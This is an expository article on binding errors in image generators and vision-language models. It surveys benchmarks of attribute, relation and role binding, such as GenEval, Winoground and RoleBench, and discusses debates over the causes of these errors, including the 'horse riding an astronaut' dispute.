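# Binding errors in generative models and the limits of specifying intent in natural language

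## What binding is and how a sentence states it

A user asks an image generator for "a red cube and a blue sphere", and the generator returns a blue cube and a red sphere. The picture has the right shapes and colours, but each colour is on the wrong shape. *Binding* is the link a sentence makes between a particular thing and its property, role or owner. A *misbinding* is an output that contains the right elements but links them wrongly.

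The error is familiar in research on generative models, the AI systems that produce images, text or actions from a written instruction. *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gave the example of "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", which could come out as a yellow sunflower and a pink flamingo. Newer systems still make the error, at least on crowded descriptions. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four commercial generators on 48 hard prompts. One prompt described three buildings, each with its own wall colour, lantern and balcony, and Hunyuan 3.0 misattributed the wall and window-frame colours of the building on the right.

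The term "binding" comes from the study of perception. Separate groups of neurons in the visual cortex respond to colour, orientation and motion, so when a scene contains several objects, the brain must work out which responses belong to the same object. How it does this is still largely an open problem, according to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) applied the term to neural networks' inability to combine information from across the network flexibly and as the context requires.

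### Attributes, relations and possessions

Attribute binding links a property such as colour, material or size to the right object. Relation binding puts the right objects in the right roles, such as chaser and chased. Possessive binding links a part or possession to its owner. Predicate notation makes these links explicit. For example, red(x) means that x is red, and chases(x, y) means that x chases y. The table gives a minimal pair for each kind of binding, which is two phrases with the same words but different bindings.

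| Binding | Phrase | Predicate notation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | a red cube and a blue sphere | red(x), cube(x), blue(y), sphere(y) |
| | a blue cube and a red sphere | blue(x), cube(x), red(y), sphere(y) |
| Relation | a dog chases a cat | dog(x), cat(y), chases(x, y) |
| | a cat chases a dog | dog(x), cat(y), chases(y, x) |
| Possessive | the girl's hat and the boy's scarf | girl(x), boy(y), hat(u), scarf(v), has(x, u), has(y, v) |
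| | the boy's hat and the girl's scarf | girl(x), boy(y), hat(u), scarf(v), has(y, u), has(x, v) |

Within each pair, the predicates stay the same and only the variables change places. The words supply the predicates, and the grammar determines which variables each predicate applies to. English does this mostly through word order and small markers such as the possessive *'s*, while Russian relies more on case endings.

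The principle of compositionality holds that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way the parts combine determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes it as a presupposition of most current work in semantics. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the classic explanation of how people can understand a new sentence from its words and grammar alone. Users of image generators depend on this principle whenever they ask for something unusual, such as "a pink spotted panda", one of the test phrases that Rassin and colleagues built from combinations that seldom appear in ordinary text or training data.

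### What the words alone leave out

Suppose a reader knows which words a request contains but not their order. From "a red cube and a blue sphere", this reader learns that there is a cube, a sphere, something red and something blue. The request could then describe either a red cube and a blue sphere or a blue cube and a red sphere, and the reader can't tell which from the words alone.

The loss grows quickly with the number of objects. There are n! ways to assign n distinct attributes to n objects, one to each. If all of them are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂(n!) bits of information. That is 1 bit for two objects, about 2.6 bits for three and about 6.9 bits for five. With five objects there are 120 possible assignments, so a random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

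Huang and colleagues generalise this idea by describing a scene with two lists. The feature code F records which features appear in the scene (red, blue, cube, sphere), and the object code O records which combinations appear as objects (red cube, blue sphere). The conditional entropy H(O | F) is the uncertainty about the objects that remains once the features are known. For n objects with one distinct attribute each, it equals log₂(n!). It is far larger when colours and shapes may recur across objects. Pairing seven colours one to one with seven shapes leaves about 12.3 bits of uncertainty, whereas Huang and colleagues calculate 47.73 bits for scenes in their data that contain all seven colours and all seven shapes.

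Huang and colleagues also found that features were preserved much better than bindings in DINOv2, a model trained to analyse images. DINOv2 condenses each picture into a single summary vector. They trained small decoders to recover from that vector which colours and shapes a picture contained, and which coloured shapes. Their best decoder made about 91% fewer errors than a constant guess on features, and 64% fewer on coloured shapes. They estimated that the vector held less than half of the binding information, while the model's full grid of vectors, which covers the picture patch by patch, held about 92%. The result concerns recognition rather than generation, and a decoder can recover information that the model itself never uses. But it does show that a representation can record features well without recording equally well which features belong together.

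In everyday language the loss is smaller than the formula suggests, because word meanings make some assignments implausible. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took a subject, a verb and an object from real sentences, removed the grammatical markings, shuffled the words, and asked people which noun was the doer. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time and Russian speakers about 87%. An error rate of 11% on a two-way choice means that grammar adds, on average, no more than about half a bit to what the three words already convey, compared with a full bit for the cube and the sphere. Mahowald and colleagues conclude that cues such as word order are necessary in at most 10–15% of such clauses. These include reversible clauses ("Ray helped Lu") and improbable ones ("The bone chewed the dog").

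A system that ignored grammar could therefore do well on typical sentences and fail on those where the user wants something unusual. A fair test has to use pairs of sentences in which plausibility doesn't help. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 test items, each with two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". To pass the caption half of the test, a model has to rate the right caption strictly higher than the wrong one for both images. A model that represents only which words a caption contains gives both captions the same rating and scores zero.

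None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested did much better than chance. These were models available in 2022 for matching images with captions, and they are well behind current systems. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced a separate benchmark and reported an error that ignoring word order doesn't explain. BLIP, a vision-language model that Thrush and colleagues had not tested, preferred "the grass is eating the horse" to the correct caption with 81% probability, even though the wrong caption is neither more grammatical nor more plausible.

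### Failures that resemble misbinding

A user who receives the wrong picture may be looking at any of several faults. The table sets misbinding beside four others.

| Failure | Request | Output | Did the wording settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbinding | a red cube and a blue sphere | a blue cube and a red sphere | Yes |
| Omission | a red cube and a blue sphere | a red cube alone | Yes |
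| Underspecification | a cube and a sphere | two grey shapes, when the user hoped for bright colours | No, it left colour open |
| Ambiguity | red cubes and spheres | red cubes and blue spheres, when the user wanted everything red | No, it has two correct readings |
| Non-compliance | a red cube and a blue sphere, without a logo | a correct restatement of the request, then a picture with a logo | Yes, and the system read it correctly |

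Omission is the easiest error to confuse with misbinding in a single overall score, but the two respond to different remedies. Rassin and colleagues had people rate images for 177 simple prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model, about 69% of the attributes were on the wrong thing and about 21% of the requested objects were missing. Attend-and-Excite, a correction method that boosts whichever requested object is weakest as the image forms, cut missing objects to 1.4% but left misplaced attributes at 64%. Rassin and colleagues' own method, which uses the grammar of the prompt, cut misplaced attributes to 24%, with missing objects at about 3%. These figures describe an old model, but they are good evidence that getting every object into the image does not by itself put the attributes in the right places.

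Ambiguity differs from a binding error because ambiguous wording has more than one correct parse, whereas no parse of "a red cube and a blue sphere" makes the cube blue. In "big dogs and cats", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the adjective may apply to the dogs alone or to both animals. Thrush and colleagues include "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass", where the child may be looking through the glass or merely have it at hand. A system that picks either reading has understood the English, even if it has guessed wrongly what the user meant.

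Non-compliance is harder to identify because the output may look the same as it would after a misreading. The benchmark by Abdoli and colleagues has separate codes for a missing element, an attribute on the wrong object, a wrong spatial relation and a breach of another explicit constraint. These codes classify errors in the picture, but determining whether the system read the constraint correctly requires other evidence, such as the system's own restatement of the request.

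Developers do not always classify the causes of failures in the same way. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on an image generator from the Qwen team, describes an automated process that assigns each failure one of three repairs. The process adds training data when the model lacks knowledge, changes the rewards when there is a problem with what training rewards, and improves the prompt rewriter for both "inaccurate instruction understanding" and badly formulated prompts. Grouping these two causes is practical for an engineer who can fix both with the same tool, but anyone asking whether ordinary language can convey an intention to a machine needs to separate misunderstood instructions from badly written ones.

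When a model misbinds attributes, the user has already stated the intent. A user who asks for a red cube and a blue sphere has said which color belongs to which object. More detail helps when a request is underspecified, and a clarifying question helps when it is ambiguous, because in both cases the system lacks information that only the user can supply. Rewording a misbound request may still help in practice, but that works around a weakness in the model, and the failure is not evidence that the original sentence was inadequate.

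### From prompt to picture

In a text-to-image system, a text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. A second network then makes the picture. In the common diffusion design, this network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, using the vectors every time. Other systems, such as Hunyuan 3.0, produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts one word after another.

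In cross-attention, regions of the emerging image draw on the vectors of particular words. For a red cube and a blue sphere to come out correctly, the attention for "red" must cover the cube and stay off the sphere, as *CoBind* (2026) points out. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading models now process the text and the image jointly in one sequence, so each can influence the other. These models must still match each word to the right region. Researchers disagree about where this matching fails, and *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) argues that the image network, rather than the text encoder, does most of the linguistic decoding.

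In many systems, a language model can rewrite the prompt before it reaches the text encoder. The Qwen system has a "Prompt Enhancer" that expands short requests into detailed descriptions, and *Lens* (2026) describes a similar component called the Reasoner. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can reason and search the web before it produces the final image. The text encoder may therefore receive a different sentence from the one the user typed, and a binding error can occur before image generation begins.

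Pictures are convenient for studying binding because they show how the system interpreted the prompt. A written reply can repeat "a red cube and a blue sphere" word for word without showing how the system understood it, but a colour picture has to show the cube in some colour. Software can do much of the checking. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, used one model to find the requested objects and another to identify the colour of each. The combined results agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% rate at which annotators agreed with one another.

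A picture can be wrong because the model misread the sentence, made a mistake in drawing, or both, and the picture alone can't show which. Some bindings are also hard to see in a picture. For example, a picture of a girl with a hat on her head shows that she is wearing it, but not whether it belongs to her.

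## Attributes assigned to the wrong object

Early users of image generators ran into attribute errors. Swimmer963 (2022), in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, described several days of experiments with DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's newest image generator. DALL-E 2 could usually give one character a list of traits, but with two characters it seemed to reassign the traits mostly at random. When Swimmer963 tried to illustrate a scene from a story, it produced two people in a room with a window but mixed up their ages, genders and hair colours.

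DALL-E 2 did better with two characters who differed in exactly one trait, such as a person with red hair and a person with blue hair. Swimmer963 pointed out that random assignment would succeed here too. If the two people are otherwise alike, swapping their hair colours gives an equally correct picture. But if the person with red hair is an adult and the person with blue hair is a child, there are two ways to combine the traits, and one is wrong. Each further difference doubles the number of combinations, so k differences allow 2^(k−1). If the characters differ in age, gender and hair colour, a random assignment is right one time in four.

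Such an exchange is a *swap*. Swimmer963 also described *leakage*, in which a property spreads to things it was not meant for. Asking for a girl with pink hair was likely to turn the walls or her clothes pink, and several pictures of Rapunzel showed a gown apparently made of hair. Leakage can occur even when the requested binding is correct, as when the girl's hair and the walls are both pink.

These are one user's impressions and include no counts. In a reply to Swimmer963, the writer Gwern predicted that known techniques would fix such faults. Later benchmarks provide a way to check the prediction for individual attributes.

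### Measuring colour errors

GenEval, the 2023 benchmark by Ghosh and colleagues, tests colour binding with 100 prompts built from one template: "a photo of a [colour] [object] and a [colour] [object]". A program picks two different kinds of object at random from 80 everyday categories and picks the colours from 11 basic ones. The model being tested generates four images for each prompt.

GenEval first uses a model to find the objects in an image. It then crops the image to each object and replaces everything around the object with plain grey. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, chooses the colour name that best fits each object. An image passes only if both objects are present and both have the right colour.

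The cropping and the grey background matter because CLIP is itself poor at telling which object has which colour. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well its classifications agreed with human annotators' judgements, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On the colour-binding prompts, agreement was 0.01 when CLIP received the whole picture and 0.49 when it received each object cropped and on grey. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.65. However, the grey background prevents the test from detecting colour that leaks into the surroundings. A picture with a correctly coloured cow and dog would pass even if the cow's colour had also spread to the sky.

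Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.17 on this test, meaning that 17% of its images passed. Its successor, Stable Diffusion XL, scored 0.23, and the best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested, IF-XL, scored 0.35. Most of these failures were not simply missing objects or an inability to produce colours. Stable Diffusion XL drew both objects 74% of the time when the prompt mentioned no colours, and it coloured a single object correctly 85% of the time. If those were the only sources of error, and they were independent, it should have passed about

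0.74 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 53%

of the colour-binding prompts. The actual figure was less than half of that. The remaining gap is a rough measure of how much harder it is to put two colours in the right places than to produce each colour alone.

Scores have since risen. The Qwen team's 2025 technical report on its open model Qwen-Image gives 0.61 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and 0.77 for Qwen-Image.

These later scores are probably too low, because GenEval's automatic judge works less well on images from newer models. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju et al., 2026) shows cases where the detector misses a plainly visible object, which counts as a failure whatever the object's colour. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen et al., 2026) compared GenEval's scores with human ratings of 500 images, covering colour, shape, texture, number and position, and found practically no correlation (−0.03).

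Human judges have also been much more favourable to models older than GPT-Image-1. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) had people label images from five open models. For four, all from 2024, colour binding was correct in 93–97% of images. For the fifth, apparently Stable Diffusion XL, the figure was 40%, compared with 23% on GenEval. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so the difference doesn't directly measure the error in GenEval's scoring. But it would be surprising if GPT-Image-1 really failed on four colour prompts in ten when four weaker models failed on fewer than one in ten.

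GenEval tests colour, which is easy to check, but not shape or texture. T2I-CompBench, another benchmark from 2023, adds both. A standard object detector can find a table but doesn't report whether it is round, so T2I-CompBench uses a model that answers questions about pictures. For a prompt such as "a round table and a fluffy chair", the model answers one question about the table and another about the chair. A single question about the whole prompt would be less reliable, because the model might answer yes to any picture with something round and something fluffy in it.

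### Recent results by attribute

Recent models seldom get a colour wrong in a short prompt. They make more errors with shape, texture and size.

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison, with 600 prompts that each come with a list of specific requirements. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the prompt, the image and the list, and marks each requirement as met or unmet. The table gives the percentage of requirements met on short English prompts. "Feature matching" covers requirements to combine several elements with their attributes, so it is the category closest to binding in general. The model that *UniGenBench++* lists as GPT-4o-1.5 is apparently OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5.

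| Model | Colour | Material | Size | Shape | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 68.5 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 36.1 | 19.9 |
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 100 | 95.3 | 94.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 99.2 | 97.6 | 93.8 | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o-1.5 | 100 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 97.9 |

The percentages imply that Nano Banana Pro, a Google model, failed 1 of 120 colour requirements and 24 of 160 shape requirements. Small differences in the table mean little, since it met 91.4% of the shape requirements, rather than 85%, on longer versions of the same prompts.

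A model can score well on colour and still struggle to combine attributes. Qwen-Image met 99.2% of the colour requirements, about the same as Nano Banana Pro, but only 81.9% of the shape requirements and 72.7% of the feature-matching requirements. A user who tried it on a few coloured objects could easily overestimate how well it would handle a more detailed description.

The human labels collected by Hayes and colleagues show a similar order. The team wrote 25 to 30 prompts to provoke each of 27 kinds of failure. The four 2024 models that did well on colour were correct on only 37–63% of the texture prompts, 30–60% of the shape prompts, and 23–43% of the prompts in a category named "scaling", which appears to concern size. Prompts written to provoke errors exaggerate how often a typical user would see one. But this is also true of the colour prompts, so the large gap between colour and the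 other attributes is still informative. Newer models may have narrowed it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *FineGRAIN (T2I)* now has human labels for 17 models, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana 2, but lists them prompt by prompt rather than giving a score for each attribute.

Pramanik and colleagues also found shape to be the weakest attribute. They tested six commercial models, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4.0 Ultra and Nano Banana, on colour, shape and texture. Shape scored lowest for all six, both on about 1,000 prompts generated from templates and on 50 written by people. The average for shape on the template prompts was between 0.25 and 0.35 out of 1. The scores are hard to interpret because a missing object counts as zero, which mixes omission with misbinding, and because they correlated only weakly with human ratings (r = 0.22). The ranking is more credible than the scores because it agrees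 with two benchmarks that used different prompts and judges.

Not all of these errors are misbindings. One UniGenBench++ prompt describes a mechanical wolf with a body made of sharp triangles. If the picture shows an ordinary robot wolf, the generator has failed to draw the triangles, not assigned them to another object. Shape is especially prone to this failure because a cube-shaped cow needs a body that is rare or absent in the training data, while a blue cow keeps the usual outline. Low shape scores therefore combine misbinding with failure to draw the shape, and none of the three benchmarks separates the two in its published scores. The distinction matters less for colour, because any recent model can produce a red or blue object when the prompt contains only that object.

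### Size, unusual combinations and objects of the same kind

The evidence of a special risk is strongest for relative size. Marjit and colleagues tested 36 models released between 2022 and 2026 on 1,000 prompts of 42 types. They divided the models into three groups by overall ability, and size binding was among the lowest-scoring types in every group. It was also a visible weakness of GPT-Image-1.5, the best model overall. The models had particular trouble with sizes that contradict experience, such as a mouse larger than the elephant beside it. Marjit and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what they have learned about the usual sizes of things rather than on the relation in the prompt.

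Their scores come from a small judge model that weights image quality and agreement with the prompt equally, so a low score for size could partly reflect badly drawn pictures. The result also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, whose judge model scored Nano Banana Pro higher on size than on shape. Both findings can be true if ordinary sizes are easy to generate. One example prompt in DynEval describes a tiny toy robot next to a large cardboard box. A generator that ignored both adjectives might still produce an acceptable picture, because toy robots are usually smaller than large boxes, but usual sizes would not help it with the mouse and the elephant.

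Size also differs from colour because a description like "much smaller" looks like a property of one object but is a relation between two. A generator can make a cube red regardless of the sphere next to it, but to make the cube much smaller than the sphere, it has to set the size of one relative to the other.

Unusual combinations are a smaller risk than they used to be. GenEval pairs objects and colours at random, so many of its prompts describe things that hardly exist, such as blue cows. When Ghosh and colleagues searched a large collection of real images for matches to these prompts as a baseline, the images they found scored zero on colour binding. Early models also did poorly, but near-perfect colour results in newer tests suggest that an odd colour is no longer a serious obstacle. Odd shapes and sizes are still more difficult, so a general warning that generators fail on "unusual"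 requests is too broad.

Models could plausibly mix up the attributes of two objects of the same kind, but the benchmarks discussed here don't measure this separately. Swimmer963 saw the problem with pairs of people and suspected it with pairs of chairs, but had explored chairs less. GenEval's colour-binding prompts never contain two objects of the same kind. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not clearly distinguish repeated objects when it scores attributes, as in "4 green chairs and 2 red chairs".

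Errors may be more likely when a prompt describes two objects of the same kind, because only their attributes distinguish them and the generator has to keep each set of attributes together. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", by contrast, each colour belongs with a different noun, and the nouns also specify which shapes to draw. In the test by Abdoli and colleagues, Hunyuan 3.0 misattributed the wall colours of one of three buildings, which fits this explanation. But that prompt was also long and crowded, so the result doesn't show that the repeated noun caused the error.

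One prompt in UniGenBench++ is for "a huge blue gear and a much smaller red gear", which combines a repeated noun with relative size. If the generator draws a huge red gear and a much smaller blue one, the picture still contains two gears, both colours and both sizes. A checker that looked for each of these separately would find nothing missing. It would have to check the larger gear's colour to catch the error.

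## Relations with the roles reversed

Like relative size, other relations can come out reversed even when everything in the prompt is in the picture. Spatial relations such as "left of", "under" and "behind" concern position. To draw a teacup under a table, a generator has to draw both objects and place the teacup correctly, and software that locates objects can check most of the result. Actions such as chasing, feeding and riding also assign roles, which linguists call the agent (the one acting) and the patient (the one acted on). Position alone doesn't determine these roles, because a mouse behind a cat may be chasing the cat or just standing there. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out that a picture of the chase also needs the right orientation, pose and gaze.

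These cues can be hard to read in a still image. In *ROLECUE*, Abtahi and Maksud (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of two people, one in red and one in blue, and asked which was performing the action. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, answered correctly for 99.4% of the pictures of eleven other actions but for only one of the 16 pictures of chasing. Two other models got all 16 right, so the pictures contained enough information to identify the chaser.

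### Human ratings of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran an early systematic test with human raters. They chose eight physical relations, such as "in" and "tied to", and seven agentic ones, such as "kicking" and "helping". They combined each relation with five random pairs of objects or agents, and DALL-E 2 produced 18 images for each of the 75 prompts. Each of 169 people looked at ten sets of images and selected every image that matched its prompt.

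On average, only 22% of raters accepted an image. Agreement was 28% for agentic relations and 17% for physical ones, but this gap may not mean that roles are easier to draw than positions. Conwell and Ullman suspected that raters were more generous with abstract relations, since many pictures of two robots touching could show one helping the other. Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) left agentic relations out of their follow-up, *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, because of this ambiguity. They observed that most people will accept the same picture of a robot and a human holding hands as either "helping" or "hindering".

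Agreement also varied widely between prompts. It was 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that its successes probably came from familiar scenes in its training images rather than from a general grasp of the relations.

The 2024 study tested DALL-E 3 on seven physical relations, using 35 prompts and 630 images. A language model normally rewrites prompts for DALL-E 3, so the team added an instruction to leave the wording alone. Agreement was 45%, compared with 17% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. Agreement tended to be higher when parts of the prompt, such as "a potato under" and "under a spoon", were common in books (a rank correlation of 0.43). This fits with the model falling back on familiar arrangements, although books are only a rough guide to its training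 data.

DALL-E 3 also made errors with negation and number. When prompted for "something that is not" a potato, a sheep or another named thing, the model usually drew that thing, and agreement was 12%. Agreement rose to 41% when the language model could rewrite the prompt. When prompted for an exact number of objects, DALL-E 3 failed most often if the number was above three. These errors differ from misbindings, but a generator that mainly matched nouns to familiar pictures would make all of them and would also reverse unusual relations.

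Neither study systematically reversed its prompts. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 30 prompts such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit" and swapped the nouns to get "a rabbit chasing a tiger". DALL-E 3 made ten images for each of the 60 prompts, and 38 students judged them.

Agreement was significantly lower for the reversed prompts. It dropped sharply for "on", "in" and "chasing", but almost not at all for "near", "touching" and "helping". One would expect this pattern if the model had trouble with direction, because "near" and "touching" mean the same in both directions, and a picture of one agent helping another can often be read either way. Fu and colleagues also inspected the reversed-prompt images that fewer than 20% of raters accepted. The great majority showed the wrong relation or reversed the roles, and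 far fewer left out a participant.

The general plausibility of a prompt explained very little. Fu and colleagues estimated each sentence's probability with a language model, and its correlation with agreement was only 0.09. DALL-E 3 also struggled with most prompts that combined two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder".

Fu and colleagues also compared people with AI models, but tested them on recognising relations rather than drawing them. In one task, participants saw pictures that did or did not follow a hidden rule about how shapes were related, then classified new pictures. People outperformed all five vision-language models, and four of the five did no better than chance on rules involving six objects. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

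The models were also poor judges of DALL-E 3's pictures. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.43 to 0.56, whereas the ratings of two random halves of the human group correlated at 0.91. This is a reason for caution about studies that score relations automatically.

### Measuring role bias

Malakouti and Kovashka devised a measure of how strongly a generator favours the familiar direction of an action. Their benchmark, RoleBench, has ten actions, each with a common scene and its unusual reverse, such as a cat chasing a mouse and a mouse chasing a cat. They scored the images with VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether a picture shows a given sentence and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. They define role bias as

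β = score for the reversed sentence − score for the requested sentence.

Suppose the prompt is "mouse chasing cat". If the picture shows this, the prompt might score 0.8 and the reversed prompt, "cat chasing mouse", 0.5, so β = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If the picture shows the cat chasing the mouse, the scores swap and β = +0.3. A positive β means the picture fits the reversed prompt better than the original.

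Detecting a default to the common scene also requires testing the opposite prompt. A generator that assigned the roles at random would average about zero on both prompts, and one that always reversed them would score positive on both. A generator that always made the cat the chaser would score positive on "mouse chasing cat" and negative on "cat chasing mouse". All five unmodified models that Malakouti and Kovashka tested showed this last pattern. The table gives their average scores as percentages.

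| Model | Unusual scene requested: score for the request | Unusual scene requested: score for the reverse | Role bias, unusual scene | Role bias, common scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 79.7 | +23.1 | −26.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 56.4 | 73.6 | +17.2 | −29.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.5 | 80.4 | +20.9 | −33.6 |
| AuraFlow2 | 74.6 | 84.7 | +10.1 | −23.6 |
| DALL-E 3 | 68.9 | 84.9 | +16.0 | −27.7 |

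Asking Stable Diffusion XL for the unusual scene seems to have made almost no difference. Its pictures scored 56.6 on the unusual sentences when those were the prompts and 57.7 when the prompts asked for the opposite. The corresponding scores for DALL-E 3 were 68.9 and 60.6, so word order had some effect, though not enough to overcome the default.

The measure's weak point is its scorer, VQAScore. If VQAScore gave "cat chasing mouse" a higher score than "mouse chasing cat" whatever the picture showed, the signs in the table would be the same. Malakouti and Kovashka acknowledge that it captures direction poorly, and they added narrower questions, such as whether the mouse is behind the cat. On these questions, the bias for unusual scenes was still positive but smaller. For Stable Diffusion XL, it was 12.1 points on questions about position and 3.6 on questions about pose. The same scorer answered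 these questions, so they are only a partial check. Fu and colleagues provide better evidence because they used human raters, who found a marked drop for reversed chasing prompts. It is therefore credible that the models default to common scenes, but how strongly they do so is uncertain.

### What the fine-tuning remedy shows about the cause

Malakouti and Kovashka argue that a shortage of training pictures of mice chasing cats can't fully explain why models fail on "mouse chasing cat", because the same models can succeed on "mouse chasing boy", which is also rare. They attribute the difference to competition from the reversed scene, since the training data contain many pictures of cats chasing mice and few of boys chasing mice.

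Malakouti and Kovashka's remedy, ReBind, teaches the two roles separately. For "mouse chasing cat", a language model proposes scenes that keep the mouse as the chaser, such as "mouse chasing boy", and scenes that keep the cat as the one chased, such as "girl chasing cat". DALL-E 3 draws these scenes from detailed descriptions, and a filter keeps the images with negative role bias. ReBind then fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL on those images, without showing it a mouse chasing a cat.

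Role bias on the unusual scenes fell from 23.1 to 7.9 points, almost entirely because the score for the reversed sentence dropped from 79.7 to 65.8. The score for the requested sentence rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. By this measure, the new pictures looked less like the common scene but hardly more like what the user had asked for.

Human judges were more positive, preferring ReBind's pictures in 78% of comparisons with RRNet, a method designed for relations that builds on an older version of Stable Diffusion. Malakouti and Kovashka's summary presents the 78% as if it applied to competing methods in general, but it is the highest of six results. Judges preferred ReBind to unmodified Stable Diffusion XL in 69% of comparisons and preferred the original in 22%. They saw only each method's three best-scoring images, so the percentages don't show how often a typical output is right.

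ReBind's success is evidence that the default is at least partly learned, since new examples weakened it without a change to the model's architecture. It doesn't establish that an excess of common scenes caused the default. In the conference slides *Role Bias in Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) say the team used plausibility as a stand-in for frequency in the training data. The team also tried training on DALL-E 3's pictures for the common and unusual prompts themselves, which reduced the bias only to 14.7 points. But DALL-E 3 often drew the common scene for both prompts, so this result doesn't show whether correct pictures of the unusual scene would have helped. A more direct test of the effect of frequency would be to remove pictures of cats chasing mice from the training data and check whether "mouse chasing cat" improved.

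### The dispute over a horse riding an astronaut

In 2022, OpenAI and the press used a picture of an astronaut riding a horse to show what DALL-E 2 could do. *Horse rides astronaut*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, discussed four attempts by Google's Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut, all of which failed. Marcus argued that such systems treat a phrase as a string of words and never work out its grammatical structure. On this view, even the picture of the astronaut on the horse succeeded through approximate matching.

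Marcus's critics attributed the failure to the model's expectations about the world. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, suggested that Imagen had rejected the request because it had acquired some common sense. Gašper Beguš, a linguist at Berkeley, wondered whether it had learned which arrangements of things usually occur. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, showed that Imagen could draw the horse on the astronaut if the prompt was worded differently. Marcus took this as a refutation of his critics, arguing that if the model could draw the scene, the fault had to lie in the connection between language and images.

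Neyshabur's result shows that Imagen was able to draw the scene, but it doesn't rule out that a prior expectation influenced its output. A more explicit prompt is stronger evidence that the user wants exactly what it describes, so a system that weighed the wording against its expectations could also change its output.

But a sensible prior about what people mean would rarely override their wording, because people who ask for a horse riding an astronaut usually want that scene as a joke. Suppose 1,000 times as many users want an astronaut on a horse as want the reverse, and one in 10,000 of the larger group accidentally swaps the nouns. There would then be 0.1 accidental requests for a horse on an astronaut for every genuine one, so the literal reading would be right about ten times in eleven. The common scene would become the better guess only if more than one in 1,000 of those users made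 this slip. These numbers are invented, but they show that a scene can be far more common than another without being the likelier meaning of a given prompt.

The evidence on role bias doesn't fully support either side. DALL-E 3's pictures matched the unusual sentences better when those sentences were the prompts, which would not have happened if the models had no access to word order. But "mouse chasing boy" did not fail, as it should have if the models tended to fail on improbable scenes in general. Of the critics' explanations, Beguš's suggestion fits these results best, because it allows a familiar arrangement of the same participants to displace the requested one. The models seem to get some information about roles from the sentence, but too little to overcome a strong association. This is a less serious fault than having no syntax at all, but it is still a fault in how the system uses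 the sentence.

Word order can also cause errors when neither reading is more plausible. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, gave image-editing models a picture of two subjects, such as a cat on the left and a dog on the right. The instruction assigned an action to each subject or specified which one acted on the other. GPT-Image was correct 94.4% of the time when the instruction named the subjects from left to right, but 79.6% when it named them from right to left. Nano Banana's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.9%. Both versions of an instruction assigned the same actions to the same subjects, so a prior about what users want can't explain the drop.

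### Human readers make related errors

People also rely on plausibility, so misunderstanding an implausible sentence does not prove ignorance of the grammar. In Fernanda Ferreira's 2003 study *The Misinterpretation of Noncanonical Sentences*, English speakers listened to sentences and named the participant that performed or underwent the action. They made more errors with passives than with actives, and had particular trouble with implausible passives such as "the dog was bitten by the man." Ferreira concluded that listeners sometimes use shortcuts, such as taking the first noun as the agent or choosing the more plausible event.

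Later work has made the interpretation less certain. In Markus Bader and Michael Meng's 2018 experiments in German, people made similar errors when they had to name a sentence's agent or patient, but did much better when they only had to judge whether the sentence was plausible. Some of the original errors may therefore have arisen after listeners had understood the sentence, when they tried to recall its agent or patient.

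The comparison with image generators is also imperfect because people seldom misread a simple active sentence, even an odd one. The generators had trouble with "a mouse chasing a cat," even though it is active and puts the agent first.

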